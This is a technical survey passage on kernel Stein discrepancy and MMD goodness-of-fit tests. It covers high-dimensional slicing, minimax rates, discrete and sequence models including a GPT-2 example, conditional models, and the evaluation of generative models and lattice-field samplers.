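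Aggregation can also combine different discrepancies. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) built two-sample tests from f-divergences, which compare distributions through the ratio of their densities and include the KL divergence. They estimate the ratio with kernels on one part of the data, compute the divergence on the rest and find the threshold by permutation. They argue that MMD suits smooth differences but can miss small local ones. No single test was consistently the best in their experiments, though at least one did well in most settings. They use aggregation to combine the tests into one.

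### Slicing high-dimensional data

Even with a good length-scale, KSD loses power in high dimensions when the model is wrong in only a few directions. Gong, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, reduce both the score and the data to one dimension. For unit vectors r and g and a function f on the real line, Stein's identity gives

E_p [(s_p(Y)·r) f(Y·g) + (r·g) f′(Y·g)] = 0.

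The vector r selects a component of the score, and g selects the direction in which f varies. Maximising over f in an RKHS of functions on the real line gives a closed form, as for KSD. The sliced discrepancy, maxSKSD, sums the squares of these maxima over d perpendicular directions r, using the best g for each. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

The directions r and g must be allowed to differ. Suppose the model is a two-dimensional standard normal, and the data have the same marginals but correlation ρ. If r and g both point along the first axis, the expression uses only the first coordinate, whose distribution matches the model's, so its average over the data is zero for every f. If g points along the second axis instead, the expression becomes −x_1 f(x_2), which has average −ρ when f(t) = t.

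The earlier example of 1,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, with one coordinate shifted by 0.5, shows how much slicing can help. With the median length-scale, the average KSD estimate was only 1.8 standard deviations above zero. With r and g both along the shifted coordinate and a length-scale of 1, the average sliced estimate is 97 standard deviations above zero in any number of dimensions. But if the statistic sums over all 10,000 coordinates, each with g = r, noise from the unshifted coordinates reduces this to about 1. Gong and colleagues observed this weakness in maxSKSD and proposed a variant that also searches for the best r.

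Good directions are hard to find because there is usually no formula for the best ones, so Gong and colleagues start from random directions and improve them with gradient steps. Their bootstrap treats the directions as fixed, so the analyst has to learn them from data not used in the test. They report that sliced tests clearly outperformed KSD on high-dimensional Gaussian problems and on a Boltzmann machine with 50 visible units.

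### The smallest difference a test can detect

Comparisons on a few examples cannot establish whether a test is as good as possible. Statisticians instead use the minimax separation rate, which is the smallest size, as a function of n, such that some test can reliably detect every difference of that size in a given class. A test is minimax optimal if it attains this rate. Schrab and colleagues had worked out how small a difference KSDAgg can detect within one such class, but not whether another test could do better.

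*Minimax Optimal Goodness-of-Fit Testing with Kernel Stein Discrepancy* measures the size of a difference by the χ² divergence, E_p u(Y)² with u = q/p − 1. The functions φ_j that belong to the weights c_j split u into components a_j = E_p [u(Y) φ_j(Y)]. In the class considered,

χ² = Σ_j a_j² and KSD² = Σ_j c_j a_j².

The weights c_j tend to zero, and the later components usually oscillate faster. KSD is therefore almost insensitive to fine detail, even when fine detail makes up most of the difference between model and data. A Stein kernel still emphasises fine detail more than its base kernel does, because it contains derivatives. In the example with ripples of frequency 5, KSD² is 25 times MMD² at the same length-scale.

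A class with unlimited fine detail would defeat every test, so the paper assumes that Σ_j a_j²/c_j^(2θ) is bounded. A larger θ means a smoother difference. The worst case for KSD is a difference Δ in the χ² divergence that lies entirely in one component, as far out as the bound allows, so that Δ is about c_j^(2θ). It adds c_j Δ to KSD², while the noise is of order 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

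Δ ≈ n^(−2θ/(2θ + 1)).

The paper proves that the KSD test cannot detect all differences below this size when θ is above 1 or the functions φ_j meet a stricter condition. Kalinke and colleagues proved that the test detects differences above this size for every θ.

A test that weighs the first J components equally can do better. Its noise is of order √J/n, and it misses only what lies beyond component J. If c_j falls like j^(−β), at most about J^(−2θβ) of the χ² divergence lies there. Balancing the two gives

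Δ ≈ n^(−4θβ/(4θβ + 1)),

and *Minimax Optimal Goodness-of-Fit Testing with Kernel Stein Discrepancy* proves that no test can improve on this rate, again under conditions on θ or φ_j. For θ = 1.5, β = 2 and 10,000 data points, the KSD rate is 0.001 and the optimal rate is 0.0002, leaving out constants.

### Spectral regularisation

The optimal test needs nearly equal weights, but the functions φ_j are unknown for most models. Spectral regularisation approximates this by replacing each weight c_j with c_j/(c_j + λ). With λ = 0.01, weights of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 become 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, so the largest is 100 times the smallest instead of 10,000. A smaller λ evens out the weights of more components but also adds more noise.

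Computing these weights exactly would require averages under the model, so the test instead uses averages over n_2 of the data points and computes the statistic on the other n_1. If the data distribution is close to the model, this replacement changes little, and if it is far away, the difference is easy to detect anyway. The test finds the eigenvectors of an n_2 × n_2 matrix of Stein kernel values, then uses random signs to set the threshold. It attains the optimal rate for differences that are smooth enough. For example, if β is at least 1.5, θ has to exceed 2/3 under the paper's main assumption.

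The best λ depends on θ and β, which are unknown, so the practical version runs the test for several values of λ and the length-scale and rejects if any result is significant. This increases the detectable difference by a factor of only order log log n. The experiments combined four values of λ with six length-scales and used the simple correction, so each of the 24 tests had a level of 0.2%.

On a Boltzmann machine with 50 visible and 40 hidden units, 1,000 data points and n_2 = 100, the regularised tests had more power than KSD with the median heuristic at every noise level. However, the regularised tests also tried several length-scales, which could explain some of the gain. KSDAgg, which tries several length-scales without regularisation, did about as well as the regularised tests with an inverse multi-quadric kernel and worse with a Gaussian kernel. Regularisation therefore added little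 here once the test had a good kernel and several length-scales. A version of the regularised tests that estimated the weights from 100 extra model draws was only slightly better, so using the data instead lost little power.

A regularised MMD test generally had the most power on problems with exact, independent draws, such as testing for uniformity on a sphere, but it did badly with Gibbs draws from the Boltzmann machine. It also required the most computation.

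### How precisely MMD and KSD can be estimated

Estimating a discrepancy is a different problem from testing whether it is zero. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (July 2026) proves that no estimator of MMD from n data points can have a worst-case error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), and the same limit holds for KSD. Earlier proofs for MMD covered only certain kernels on Euclidean space, while the new proofs also apply to data such as curves or graphs and to unbounded kernels, which include most Stein kernels.

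The proof constructs two distributions that are too similar to tell apart with n points but have different discrepancies. The same argument works with normal distributions. Suppose the model is N(0, 1) and the data come from either N(0, 1) or N(0.1, 1). With 100 data points, the KL divergence between the two possible samples is 0.5, and a standard inequality limits how well any procedure can distinguish them. With a Gaussian kernel of length-scale 1, KSD is 0 in the first case and 0.076 in the second. Any estimator of KSD is therefore off by at least 0.038, with a probability of at least 25%, in at least one of the two cases.

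The square root of the usual V-statistic estimates KSD at the optimal n^(−1/2) rate, and so does its Nyström approximation when m is large enough. The test based on the V-statistic is nevertheless not optimal. These results are compatible because a test does not have to estimate KSD and can weight the components of the difference in other ways, as spectral regularisation does.

The table compares the methods. Times leave out the bootstrap and assume as many model draws as data points for MMD.

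| Method | Time grows like | Splits the data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSD, all pairs | n² | No | Level in large samples; detects differences above n^(−2θ/(2θ + 1)) |
| KSD, linear-time | n | No | Level in large samples |
| FSSD, tuned locations | n, for fixed J | Yes | Level in large samples |
| Nyström KSD, m points | mn + m³ | No | Same as KSD with all pairs, if m is large enough |
| MMD, learned kernel | n², after training | Yes | Level at any sample size |
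| MMDAgg, KSDAgg, L length-scales | L n² | No | Level at any sample size for MMD, in large samples for KSD |
| Sliced KSD, d directions | d n², after the search | Yes | Level in large samples |
| Regularised KSD, n = n_1 + n_2 | n_1² + n_1 n_2² + n_2³ | Yes | Level in large samples; optimal separation rate for smooth enough differences |

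## Discrete data, sequences and conditional models (2018 onwards)

Models of discrete data, such as words or links in a network, have no score because the gradient of log f is not defined. For many of these models, the formula for log f still makes sense at fractional values, but differentiating it does not give a valid Stein operator.

A model of two coupled spins shows the problem. The spins x_1 and x_2 are each 1 or −1, and f(x) is 3 when they are equal and 1 when they differ. Z is then 8, so the two aligned states have probability 3/8 each and the two opposed states 1/8 each. Up to a constant, log f(x) is 0.55 x_1x_2, and its derivative with respect to x_1 is 0.55 x_2. For the function g_1(x) = x_1 (and g_2 = 0), the continuous operator gives 0.55 x_1x_2 + 1. Its average under the model is 1.27 instead of zero, because integration by parts does not hold for a sum over four separate points.

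### Ratios between neighbouring states

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Discrete Distributions via Stein Discrepancy*, replaced the derivative with a difference. They arrange the possible values of each coordinate in a cycle. Let x^{i+} be the state x with coordinate i moved to its next value, and x^{i−} the state with that coordinate moved back. For binary data both moves flip the coordinate. The discrete score has the components

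s_{p,i}(x) = 1 − p(x^{i+})/p(x) = 1 − f(x^{i+})/f(x).

Z cancels in the ratio. The discrete Stein operator is

(T_p g)(x) = Σ_i [g_i(x^{i−}) − (f(x^{i+})/f(x)) g_i(x)].

To see that its average under the model is zero, multiply by p(x) and sum over all states. The first term gives Σ_x p(x) g_i(x^{i−}) and the second gives Σ_x p(x^{i+}) g_i(x). These sums contain the same terms in a different order, since moving forward undoes moving back. For the two spins, with g_2 = 0, the operator takes these values:

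| State | Probability | (T_p g)(x) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3/8 | g_1(−1, 1) − g_1(1, 1)/3 |
| (−1, 1) | 1/8 | g_1(1, 1) − 3 g_1(−1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | 1/8 | g_1(−1, −1) − 3 g_1(1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | 3/8 | g_1(1, −1) − g_1(−1, −1)/3 |

The average includes g_1(1, 1) twice, with weights −1/8 and 1/8, so these terms cancel. The other three values cancel in the same way.

The closed form and the bootstrap then follow as in the continuous case. Yang and colleagues use the kernel exp(−H(x, y)), where H is the fraction of coordinates where x and y differ. If the data are two independent spins, each up half the time, KSD² for the coupled model is 0.71.

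KSD is zero only when the two distributions are equal, provided that the set of states is finite, both distributions give every state a positive probability, and the matrix of kernel values over all states is strictly positive definite. The proof uses the fact that the ratios determine the distribution, because multiplying them along a path between any two states gives the relative probability of those states.

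### Tests on magnets, Boltzmann machines and networks

Yang and colleagues compared their test with MMD on three models. The first was the Ising model of a magnet, on a 10 by 10 grid of spins in which neighbours tend to align. The second was a restricted Boltzmann machine with 50 binary visible units and 25 hidden units. The third was an exponential random graph model, in which a network's probability depends on its numbers of edges, triangles and pairs of edges that share a node. Each draw came from a separate Markov chain of 100,000 steps. MMD used as many model draws as data points.

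KSD detected wrong models more often than MMD in most settings. The exception was the 20-node network model, where MMD had more power when the data had a slight excess of edges sharing a node. Yang and colleagues suspect that this excess subtly changes the overall structure of the network, whereas their operator compares networks that differ in a single edge. They suggest operators that change several edges at once.

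Choosing a kernel is also harder for discrete data. A kernel that is 1 for identical states and 0 otherwise treats almost every pair of points in a large space as equally unrelated. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2022) avoids this choice by fitting parameters with a discrete Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the discrete scores of model and data. Computing it takes time proportional to nd instead of n²d, and it also works for counts with no upper limit.

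### Operators with bounded weights

The ratios in the discrete score can be very large. In an Ising model at temperature 1, flipping a spin that opposes all four of its neighbours multiplies the probability by e⁸, or about 3,000. *Gradient Estimation with Discrete Stein Operators* (2022) warns that such ratios often cause high variance and numerical instability, and describes alternatives with bounded weights. They have the form

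(A_p u)(x) = Σ_{x′} r(x, x′) (u(x′) − u(x)),

where x′ runs over the chosen neighbours of x and u is an ordinary function with one value per state. The rates r must satisfy p(x) r(x, x′) = p(x′) r(x′, x), so that under the model the terms for each pair of neighbours cancel. The Barker operator uses r(x, x′) = f(x′)/(f(x) + f(x′)), which is always below one. For the two spins, the rate from an aligned to an opposed state is 1/4 and the rate back is 3/4.

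Bounded rates do not remove the difficulty with separated modes. Suppose the model makes up and down equally likely for aligned pairs, but 90% of the aligned pairs in the data point up, while the opposed states have the same probabilities in the data as in the model. With the kernel above, the Barker version of KSD² is 0.028 if the model makes an aligned state three times as probable as an opposed one. If the model makes it 1,000 times as probable, KSD² falls to 8 × 10⁻⁷, because a path between the two aligned states has to pass through a very improbable opposed state.

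### Sequences of varying length

These operators apply to any discrete set, given a choice of which states are neighbours. *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models* (Baum, Kanagawa and Gretton, 2023) specifies neighbours for variable-length sequences of symbols. Earlier tests, including the one for topic models of text, required all sequences to have the same length.

The neighbours of a sequence are the sequences produced by one edit, which inserts, deletes or replaces a symbol at any of the last J positions. Every edit must be reversible, so each insertion needs a matching deletion and vice versa. A chain of edits must also connect any two sequences, or the probability ratios between neighbours would not determine the relative probability of those two sequences.

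A text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about two million neighbours, and the Stein kernel for two texts sums kernel values over all pairs of their neighbours. In Baum and colleagues' experiments, limiting the replacement symbols at each position to a few had no notable effect on power, but allowing edits at more positions increased it a great deal.

The tests used two kernels for strings. One is a Hamming kernel, which compares sequences position by position and is zero if their lengths differ. The other counts the runs of t consecutive symbols that two sequences share, wherever they occur, and rescales the count so that long sequences do not dominate. The second kernel gave more power on average over 12 Markov chain problems. The table shows how often tests with that kernel rejected the model in five of those problems.

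| Error in the model | Sequences, mean length | KSD, edits at the end only | KSD, edits anywhere | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk never pauses, but the data sometimes do | 30, length 8 | 44% | 100% | 62% |
| Wrong second-order Markov chain | 8, length 20 | 4% | 91% | 67% |
| Wrong second-order Markov chain | 8, length 8 | 7% | 48% | 13% |
| Wrong distribution of the first symbol | 30, length 8 | 8% | 5% | 13% |
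| Wrong distribution of lengths | 30, length 8 (model), 20 (data) | 3% | 4% | 69% |
| Average over all 12 problems | | 17% | 62% | 58% |

KSD does best when the model has the wrong transitions between symbols. If a sequence contains a transition with very low probability under the model, it is much less probable than some of its neighbours, so even a rare fault has a clear effect on KSD. In a separate experiment, the data paused only at one of eight symbols, and KSD again beat MMD with 100 model draws. With only 30 data sequences, unlimited draws would have reduced the standard deviation of the MMD estimate under a correct model by less than a quarter.

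Most of these comparisons used a parametric bootstrap, which sets the threshold by computing KSD on many samples drawn from the model. Sampling is easy for Markov chains, but models that are hard to sample need the random-weight bootstrap.

### When the neighbourhood hides the error

If replacements are the only edits allowed, no chain of edits connects sequences of different lengths. The test then compares the model and the data only within each length, so KSD is exactly zero if the model is wrong only in its distribution of lengths.

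Adding insertions and deletions fixes this in theory, but the table shows almost no improvement in practice. In the length problem, a sequence ends after each symbol with probability 1/8 under the model and 1/20 under the data distribution. Adding one more symbol multiplies the total probability by 0.875 under the model and by 0.95 under the data distribution. These factors differ by only 9%, although the data sequences are two and a half times as long on average. The difference builds up over many insertions, but the operator uses only one at a time. Baum and colleagues advise testing length directly with a classical test if it matters.

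The kernel can also cause a test to miss an error. In another of the 12 problems, the model generated independent binary symbols, while in the data each symbol determined the next. Each test with the shared-run kernel, including MMD, rejected the model in at most 9% of trials.

Baum and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They tested GPT-2's continuations of the prompt "How are", restricted to outputs that end in a question mark within five tokens. This restriction introduces an unknown normalising constant, the total probability of all such questions. The data also included continuations of "Where is". With 50 questions, KSD had more power than MMD, even though it edited only the end of each question and considered only the 16 most likely tokens there.

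Those shortcuts may have disconnected the neighbourhood. Getting from "Where is my pigeon?" to "Where is the cat?" by single edits at the end requires passing through "Where is my?", which the model in this set-up probably never produces. KSD would then miss an error in the relative frequency of the two kinds of question. The approach would also have to use much less computation before it could be used to evaluate long texts, where most of the evidence lies far from the last token.

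### Models of y given x

A conditional model, such as a regression model or a model of taxi drop-off locations given pick-up locations, specifies the distribution of y given x but not the distribution of x. The joint score is then unknown, because its x-component involves the density of x. The score in y, ∇_y log p(y|x), can still be computed without the normalising constant, even when that constant depends on x.

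Jitkrittum, Kanagawa and Schölkopf (2020), in *Testing Goodness of Fit of Conditional Density Models with Kernels*, built a test from this score. For data pairs (x_i, y_i), their kernel conditional Stein discrepancy (KCSD) is the average

E [k(X, X′) h_p((X, Y), (X′, Y′))].

Here h_p is the usual Stein kernel for y, with the score at each y conditioned on its paired x, and k is a kernel on x. The null hypothesis is that the model is correct for almost every x that occurs.

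The factor k(X, X′) prevents errors at different values of x from cancelling. Suppose x and y are standard normal with correlation 0.5, but the model makes y standard normal whatever x is. The model matches the marginal distribution of y exactly, so the discrepancy would be zero without k. With Gaussian kernels of length-scale 1 on both variables, it is 0.033.

The test requires y to be continuous with a differentiable conditional density. Both kernels must be rich enough, as Gaussian and inverse multi-quadric kernels are. The analyst must also fix the model's parameters beforehand. The bootstrap and computing time are the same as for ordinary KSD.

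A second version of the test measures the misfit at a few values of x, using 30% of the data to choose values where the misfit is easiest to detect. This version had the most power in a simulation where the model's noise variance was right almost everywhere but up to 11 times too large in a small region. In another simulation, the model lacked a small quadratic term in the true mean, so the misfit was spread over all x, and KCSD did better than the second version. MMD had less power than the best Stein test in both simulations.

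Jitkrittum and colleagues also trained a neural network on five million New York taxi trips to predict drop-off locations. They used 12,000 other trips to compare the network's fit at two pick-up points. The measure of misfit was higher at the point where the predicted drop-off clusters did not match the real ones.

In *Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (October 2026), Matteucci and Kalinke removed the restriction to continuous y in Euclidean space. Their construction takes any Stein operator that identifies the right distribution of y at each x, and combines the results across x with a kernel. It therefore covers discrete y, using the operator of Yang and colleagues, as well as angles and other data on curved surfaces. They prove that the discrepancy is zero exactly when the model is right for almost every x, without requiring the data to have a density. For continuous y in Euclidean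 space, the construction gives the 2020 discrepancy. Because the new discrepancy is an ordinary KSD on (x, y) pairs, existing results on the random-sign bootstrap and the Nyström approximation also apply.

Matteucci and Kalinke tested it on simulated pairs of angles, like those that describe the shape of a protein's backbone, and on rankings of six items. They arranged all 720 possible rankings in a cycle, with one swap at each step. When the model was five times too concentrated everywhere, KSD and MMD had similar power. When it used the wrong concentration only with probability 0.2, KSD had more power, and on rankings MMD barely detected the error. The MMD test replaces y with model draws in half of the data and compares the result with the other half, so some of the difference in power may come from its smaller samples.

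The same method gives a test for other types of data once a Stein operator is known for them. *Standardisation-function Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Xu, 2022) lists tests for censored survival times, directions and networks.

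## Deep energy-based models and normalising flows (2020 onwards)

In a Stein test, a neural network can either define the model p or generate the samples compared with it. In machine learning, the network is usually p, and the test compares its score with real data such as images. In physics, a theory often supplies the target density p up to its normalising constant Z, and the network is a flow trained to sample from p. The flow's samples then take the place of the data. The formula for KSD is the same in both uses, but it can detect different faults in each.

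### Why test a flow whose likelihood is exact

Log-likelihood ranks flows but does not show whether the best one fits. In *Learning the Stein Discrepancy for Training and Evaluating Energy-Based Models without Sampling*, Grathwohl and colleagues trained a flow on MNIST's 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Its negative log-likelihood fell from about 2.0 to 1.8 bits per pixel during training, or by about 157 bits per image. Nobody knows whether a perfect model would score 1.79 or 1.2, whereas its discrepancy would be zero.

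Likelihood also barely penalises bad samples. Suppose a model produces a perfect digit 1% of the time and random noise otherwise. Its density at a real digit is at least 1% of the true density, so its log-likelihood is at most 6.6 bits per image, or 0.008 bits per pixel, below that of a perfect model. Xu and Reinert, in *A Kernelised Stein Statistic for Assessing Implicit Generative Models* (2022), also warn that log-likelihood does not directly measure sample quality. KSD computed on real digits would miss this fault too if the noise has negligible density there, because the model's score would be almost the same as a perfect model's. MMD would detect it easily because it uses samples from the model.

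### A trained critic in place of the kernel

Realistic samples do not prove that an energy-based model is good. Maximum-likelihood training needs Markov chain samples at every step, and in practice the chains are short. Grathwohl and colleagues explain that such training fits the distribution of the short chains to the data, so the model's density can still be wrong.

The sampler's settings add a further distortion. To draw images from their models, Grathwohl and colleagues multiplied the score by 1 at each step and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Langevin sampling with that multiplier requires a standard deviation of about 1.4. Noise of 0.01 is instead correct for the model's density raised to the power 20,000, so the draws gather near the density's peaks. An MMD computed from these draws would reflect the sampler's settings as much as the model.

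Their learned Stein discrepancy (LSD) therefore uses only the score. It replaces the RKHS function in KSD with a neural network g, called the critic, which maps each data point to a vector of the same dimension. Training maximises

E_q [s_p(X)·g(X) + Σ_i ∂g_i(X)/∂x_i] − λ E_q ‖g(X)‖².

The first average is the LSD, and the penalty prevents the critic from increasing it just by scaling up its output. By Stein's identity, the LSD equals E_q [δ(X)·g(X)], where δ is the score difference s_p − s_q, so the optimal critic is δ/(2λ). With λ = 1/2, the value used for the Boltzmann machines below, the optimal critic is δ and the LSD equals the Fisher divergence. Learning the score difference from data thus avoids the unknown constant in score matching.

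Computing the sum of derivatives normally takes one backward pass through the network per dimension, or 784 for an MNIST image. Grathwohl and colleagues estimate it in a single pass by drawing a Gaussian vector ε and computing εᵀJε, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of g. The average of εᵀJε over ε equals the sum.

For a goodness-of-fit test with 1,000 data points, the procedure is:

1. Use 800 points to train the critic, 100 to choose among its versions and 100 for the test.
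2. Train the critic to maximise the mean of (T_p g)(x) divided by its standard deviation, since this ratio determines the power.
3. On the 100 test points, compute t = √100 × mean/standard deviation.
4. Reject the model at the 5% level if t exceeds 1.645.

The normal threshold is valid for large samples because the critic is fixed before the test, so the test uses an average of independent terms whose mean is zero if the model is correct. In 200 simulated tests at each of three dimensions, the distribution of the test statistic t did not detectably differ from normal.

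Splitting the data weakens the test. For example, if the model is N(0, 1) and the data come from N(0.5, 1), the ideal critic is constant and t becomes the usual statistic for testing a mean. It averages 5 on 100 test points, but would average 16 if all 1,000 points were used for testing.

Grathwohl and colleagues compared the tests on Gaussian-Bernoulli restricted Boltzmann machines with 50, 100 and 200 visible units, adding noise to the matrix B as in the 2016 experiments. At 50 dimensions, LSD did about as well as the linear-time kernel tests, including FSSD. At higher dimensions, it had more power than those tests but no more than KSD computed over all pairs, which it matched. LSD's computation grows only linearly with the data, unlike that of all-pairs KSD, but its neural critic has to be trained for every model.

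LSD was better for ranking models by the size of their error. When the critic was trained to maximise the penalised discrepancy, LSD stayed close to its theoretical value even in 200 dimensions, and it separated small errors more clearly than KSD with a learned length-scale.

The flow's likelihood is known, so it can be used to check this ranking. Grathwohl and colleagues saved ten versions of the flow during training and scored each on the 10,000 MNIST test images, using 8,000 to train the critic, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 to compute the score. The LSD fell along with the negative log-likelihood. The score-matching objective was not closely related to likelihood, even though it differs from the Fisher divergence only by a constant. Both methods therefore estimate the same quantity, so the difference must come from how they estimate it.

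### Testing real digits against a flow

"KSD Aggregated Goodness-of-fit Test" introduces KSDAgg, which combines tests at many length-scales, and examines whether KSD can distinguish real MNIST digits from the distribution of a trained flow. Some of the flow's samples look like digits and others plainly do not. The experiment used between 100 and 500 images, an inverse multi-quadric kernel and 21 length-scales, from the median distance between images down to about a millionth of it. The thresholds were set by computing KSD on fresh draws from the flow, which take little compute to generate.

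All the tests rejected about 5% of the time over 200 repetitions when the images came from the flow. On real images, only KSDAgg had high power. The power of KSD with the median length-scale hardly rose as the sample grew to 500. Even a test that chose its length-scale on extra data did badly. It picked the largest available, about 2,437, because its criterion approximates power only in large samples, and 500 images are too few in 784 dimensions. Whenever KSDAgg rejected, the smallest length-scale, about 0.002, was among those that gave a significant result.

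With a Gaussian kernel, a length-scale of 0.002 would make every pair of different images contribute almost nothing to the test statistic, but the inverse multi-quadric kernel decays slowly enough to avoid this. A failure to reject at the median length-scale is therefore poor evidence that an image model fits.

A rejection also doesn't show what is wrong with the model. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, and most pixels in a digit are exactly zero. A smooth density can only approximate this distribution, so the test may reject because of the discrete pixel values rather than malformed digits. Adding noise to the pixels before modelling, as Grathwohl and colleagues do for their energy-based models, removes the discreteness, provided noise is added to the test images in the same way.

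### Generators without a density

For GANs and other generators without a density, Xu and Reinert estimate the score from generated samples. Each component of the score is the slope of the log density of one coordinate given all the others, so they learn these one-dimensional conditional scores by score matching on N generated points. They insert the estimates into a Stein kernel and average over the n real data points. They set the threshold by drawing many fresh samples of size n from the generator and recomputing the statistic on each. Increasing N can improve the score estimate without any new data.

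Conditioning one pixel on hundreds of others is hard, so one version of the test conditions on their mean. This version can detect only errors that change a pixel's distribution given that mean.

Another weakness of the operator, as the paper defines it, is that score errors of opposite sign can cancel. The operator applies the same scalar function to every coordinate and averages the results, whereas ordinary KSD allows a different function for each coordinate. For a two-dimensional standard normal model and normal data with mean (1, −1), the errors are −1 and 1, so they cancel and the discrepancy is zero.

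Xu and Reinert tested several generators on 100 MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, using 600 generated images, and on 200 colour photographs from CIFAR-10 reduced to 8 by 8, using 800. The table gives rejection rates at the 5% level. DCGAN is a GAN built from convolutional networks, and NCSN is an early score-based relative of diffusion models.

| Source of the generated sample | Estimated-score KSD | Same, given the mean | MMDAgg |
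|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: DCGAN | 92% | 100% | 73% |
| MNIST: variational autoencoder | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| MNIST: NCSN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST: real images | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10: DCGAN | 68% | 74% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10: NCSN | 73% | 81% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10: photographs from CIFAR-10.1 | 92% | 96% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10: real images | 6% | 2% | 7% |

The estimated-score tests had at least as much power as MMDAgg against every generator. But all three tests rejected the real photographs of CIFAR-10.1 more often than the output of either network. At 8 by 8 pixels, the tests mostly compare colour and coarse layout, so these rejection rates do not measure how realistic the generators' pictures look.

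Xu and Reinert left standard MMD tests out of the comparison, arguing that these tests need samples of similar size to keep their significance level. The permutation test does not have this requirement.

### From pixels to learned features

Shrinking the images is one way to cope with raw pixels, which give MMD a poor measure of similarity. If a black image contains a vertical white stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, moving the stroke sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, while deleting it changes only 20. A Gaussian kernel on pixels therefore treats the original as more similar to a blank image than to the shifted one.

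The usual remedy is to apply the kernel to features φ(x) from a trained network. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the squared MMD between features from an image-recognition network, with the kernel

k(x, y) = (φ(x)·φ(y)/D + 1)³,

where D is the number of features. They developed it after identifying problems with the Fréchet Inception distance, which ignores the third moments that the cubic kernel compares.

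A KID of zero is weak evidence that two distributions are equal, because the kernel is polynomial and the network may discard important details such as fine texture. Xu and Reinert note that these scores can compare generators but come without a significance test. A permutation test on the features would provide one, as long as the network was trained on other data.

KSD is harder to apply in feature space, because the score there would require the density of φ(x), which is another intractable integral. It can instead combine a kernel on features, k(φ(x), φ(y)), with the model's score in pixel space. The Stein kernel then contains derivatives of φ.

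English, Lai and colleagues (2026) write in *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* that small samples of complex data remain difficult for two-sample tests. They use denoising networks instead of a fixed kernel. They scale every point x in both samples down to ax and add Gaussian noise of variance σ². The best possible denoiser predicts x from the noisy point. If this denoiser is the same for both samples at even one noise level, the distributions are equal. For N(0, 1) and N(μ, 1), with a = 0.5 and σ² = 0.375, the two denoisers differ by 0.6μ everywhere.

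English and colleagues train a denoiser on each sample, compare the denoisers' prediction errors on held-out points over many noise levels, and set the test's threshold by permutation. The test's false positive rate stays controlled at the chosen level however badly the networks are trained. On Gaussian mixtures and three sets of images, its power was up to 33 percentage points higher than that of the strongest existing test with the same total amount of data. The best version of the test varied with the type of data, so an analyst still has to choose which version to use.

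### Flows that sample physical systems

In lattice field theory, physicists represent a field by its values on a grid, and the target density is exp(−S)/Z, where the action S has an explicit formula. A flow trained to approximate this target has an exact density of its own, q(x). Its errors can therefore be corrected by weighting each draw by w(x) = exp(−S(x))/q(x), as *Studying Effective String Theory using deep generative models* (2025) describes. The usual measure of quality is the effective sample size,

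ESS = (Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i²,

in which Z cancels. If all N weights are equal, ESS is N. *Machine-learning approaches to accelerating lattice simulations* (2025) treats a larger ESS as the sign of a more precise flow.

Iso and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale*, show that ESS can mislead. Small errors in many short-distance modes of the field multiply together in the weights, so ESS/N can shrink exponentially with the volume even if every long-distance average is accurate. In an exactly solvable theory, they built two samplers with similar ESS, but one gave a 32% error in the susceptibility, which measures large-scale fluctuations, and the other gave none. In a harder theory near its critical point, trained diffusion samplers had an ESS below 0.1% of N on a 64 by 64 lattice but reproduced low moments of the average field to within a few percent. Iso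 and Wang propose recomputing the overlap after removing all modes above a chosen frequency, which isolates the long-distance errors.

KSD offers another check, using the target's score, −∇S, and the draws. It doesn't need the density q, so it also works for samplers whose density is unknown. It can evaluate the corrected sample too, because Stein discrepancies apply to any weighted set of points, as Liu and colleagues stress in their monograph. With weights w_i normalised to sum to one, the squared KSD is Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j h_p(x_i, x_j).

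On large lattices, however, KSD has much the same problem as ESS. In the table's example, the target is standard normal in 4,096 modes, the number on a 64 by 64 lattice, and the kernel is Gaussian with the median length-scale. The 1,000 draws come from a sampler with the wrong means.

| Error in the sampler | ESS/N | KSD² estimate, in null standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One important mode off by 0.5 | 78% | 2.8 |
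| Every mode off by 0.05 | 0.004% | 113 |

The second sampler scores far worse on both measures, although it captures the important mode ten times more accurately. Sliced KSD can assess that mode alone.

A missing mode is harder to detect. If a flow perfectly reproduces one of two equally likely, well-separated states and never samples the other, all its importance weights are equal and the computed effective sample size (ESS) is 100%. KSD is also close to zero, because it is insensitive to the relative probabilities of well-separated modes.

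### Probability between the peaks

Flows trained on simulated data tend to make the opposite mistake and fill gaps that should be empty. In *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data*, Kaiser, Karsch and colleagues (2026) trained flows on simulations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons. The flows learned the joint distribution of two measured quantities, the action and the chiral condensate, for any given coupling strength, quark mass and lattice size. A successful flow would save researchers from simulating every combination of these three settings.

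Kaiser and colleagues used MMD to compare the flow's draws with the simulations. MMD was higher on the largest lattice and for small quark masses, where the distribution has two pronounced peaks. When they left one mass or lattice size out of the training data, MMD was highest for the combinations left out, though the flow's averages still agreed well with the simulations. They used these values to compare fits, without a rejection threshold. A standard permutation test would not give a valid threshold, because successive draws in a simulation are correlated.

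The main error was spurious probability between the two peaks. Maximum-likelihood training allows this because it penalises a model severely for giving low probability to observed data, but only mildly for giving probability to regions without data. The error biased estimates of the critical quark mass, at which the type of phase transition changes, downwards.

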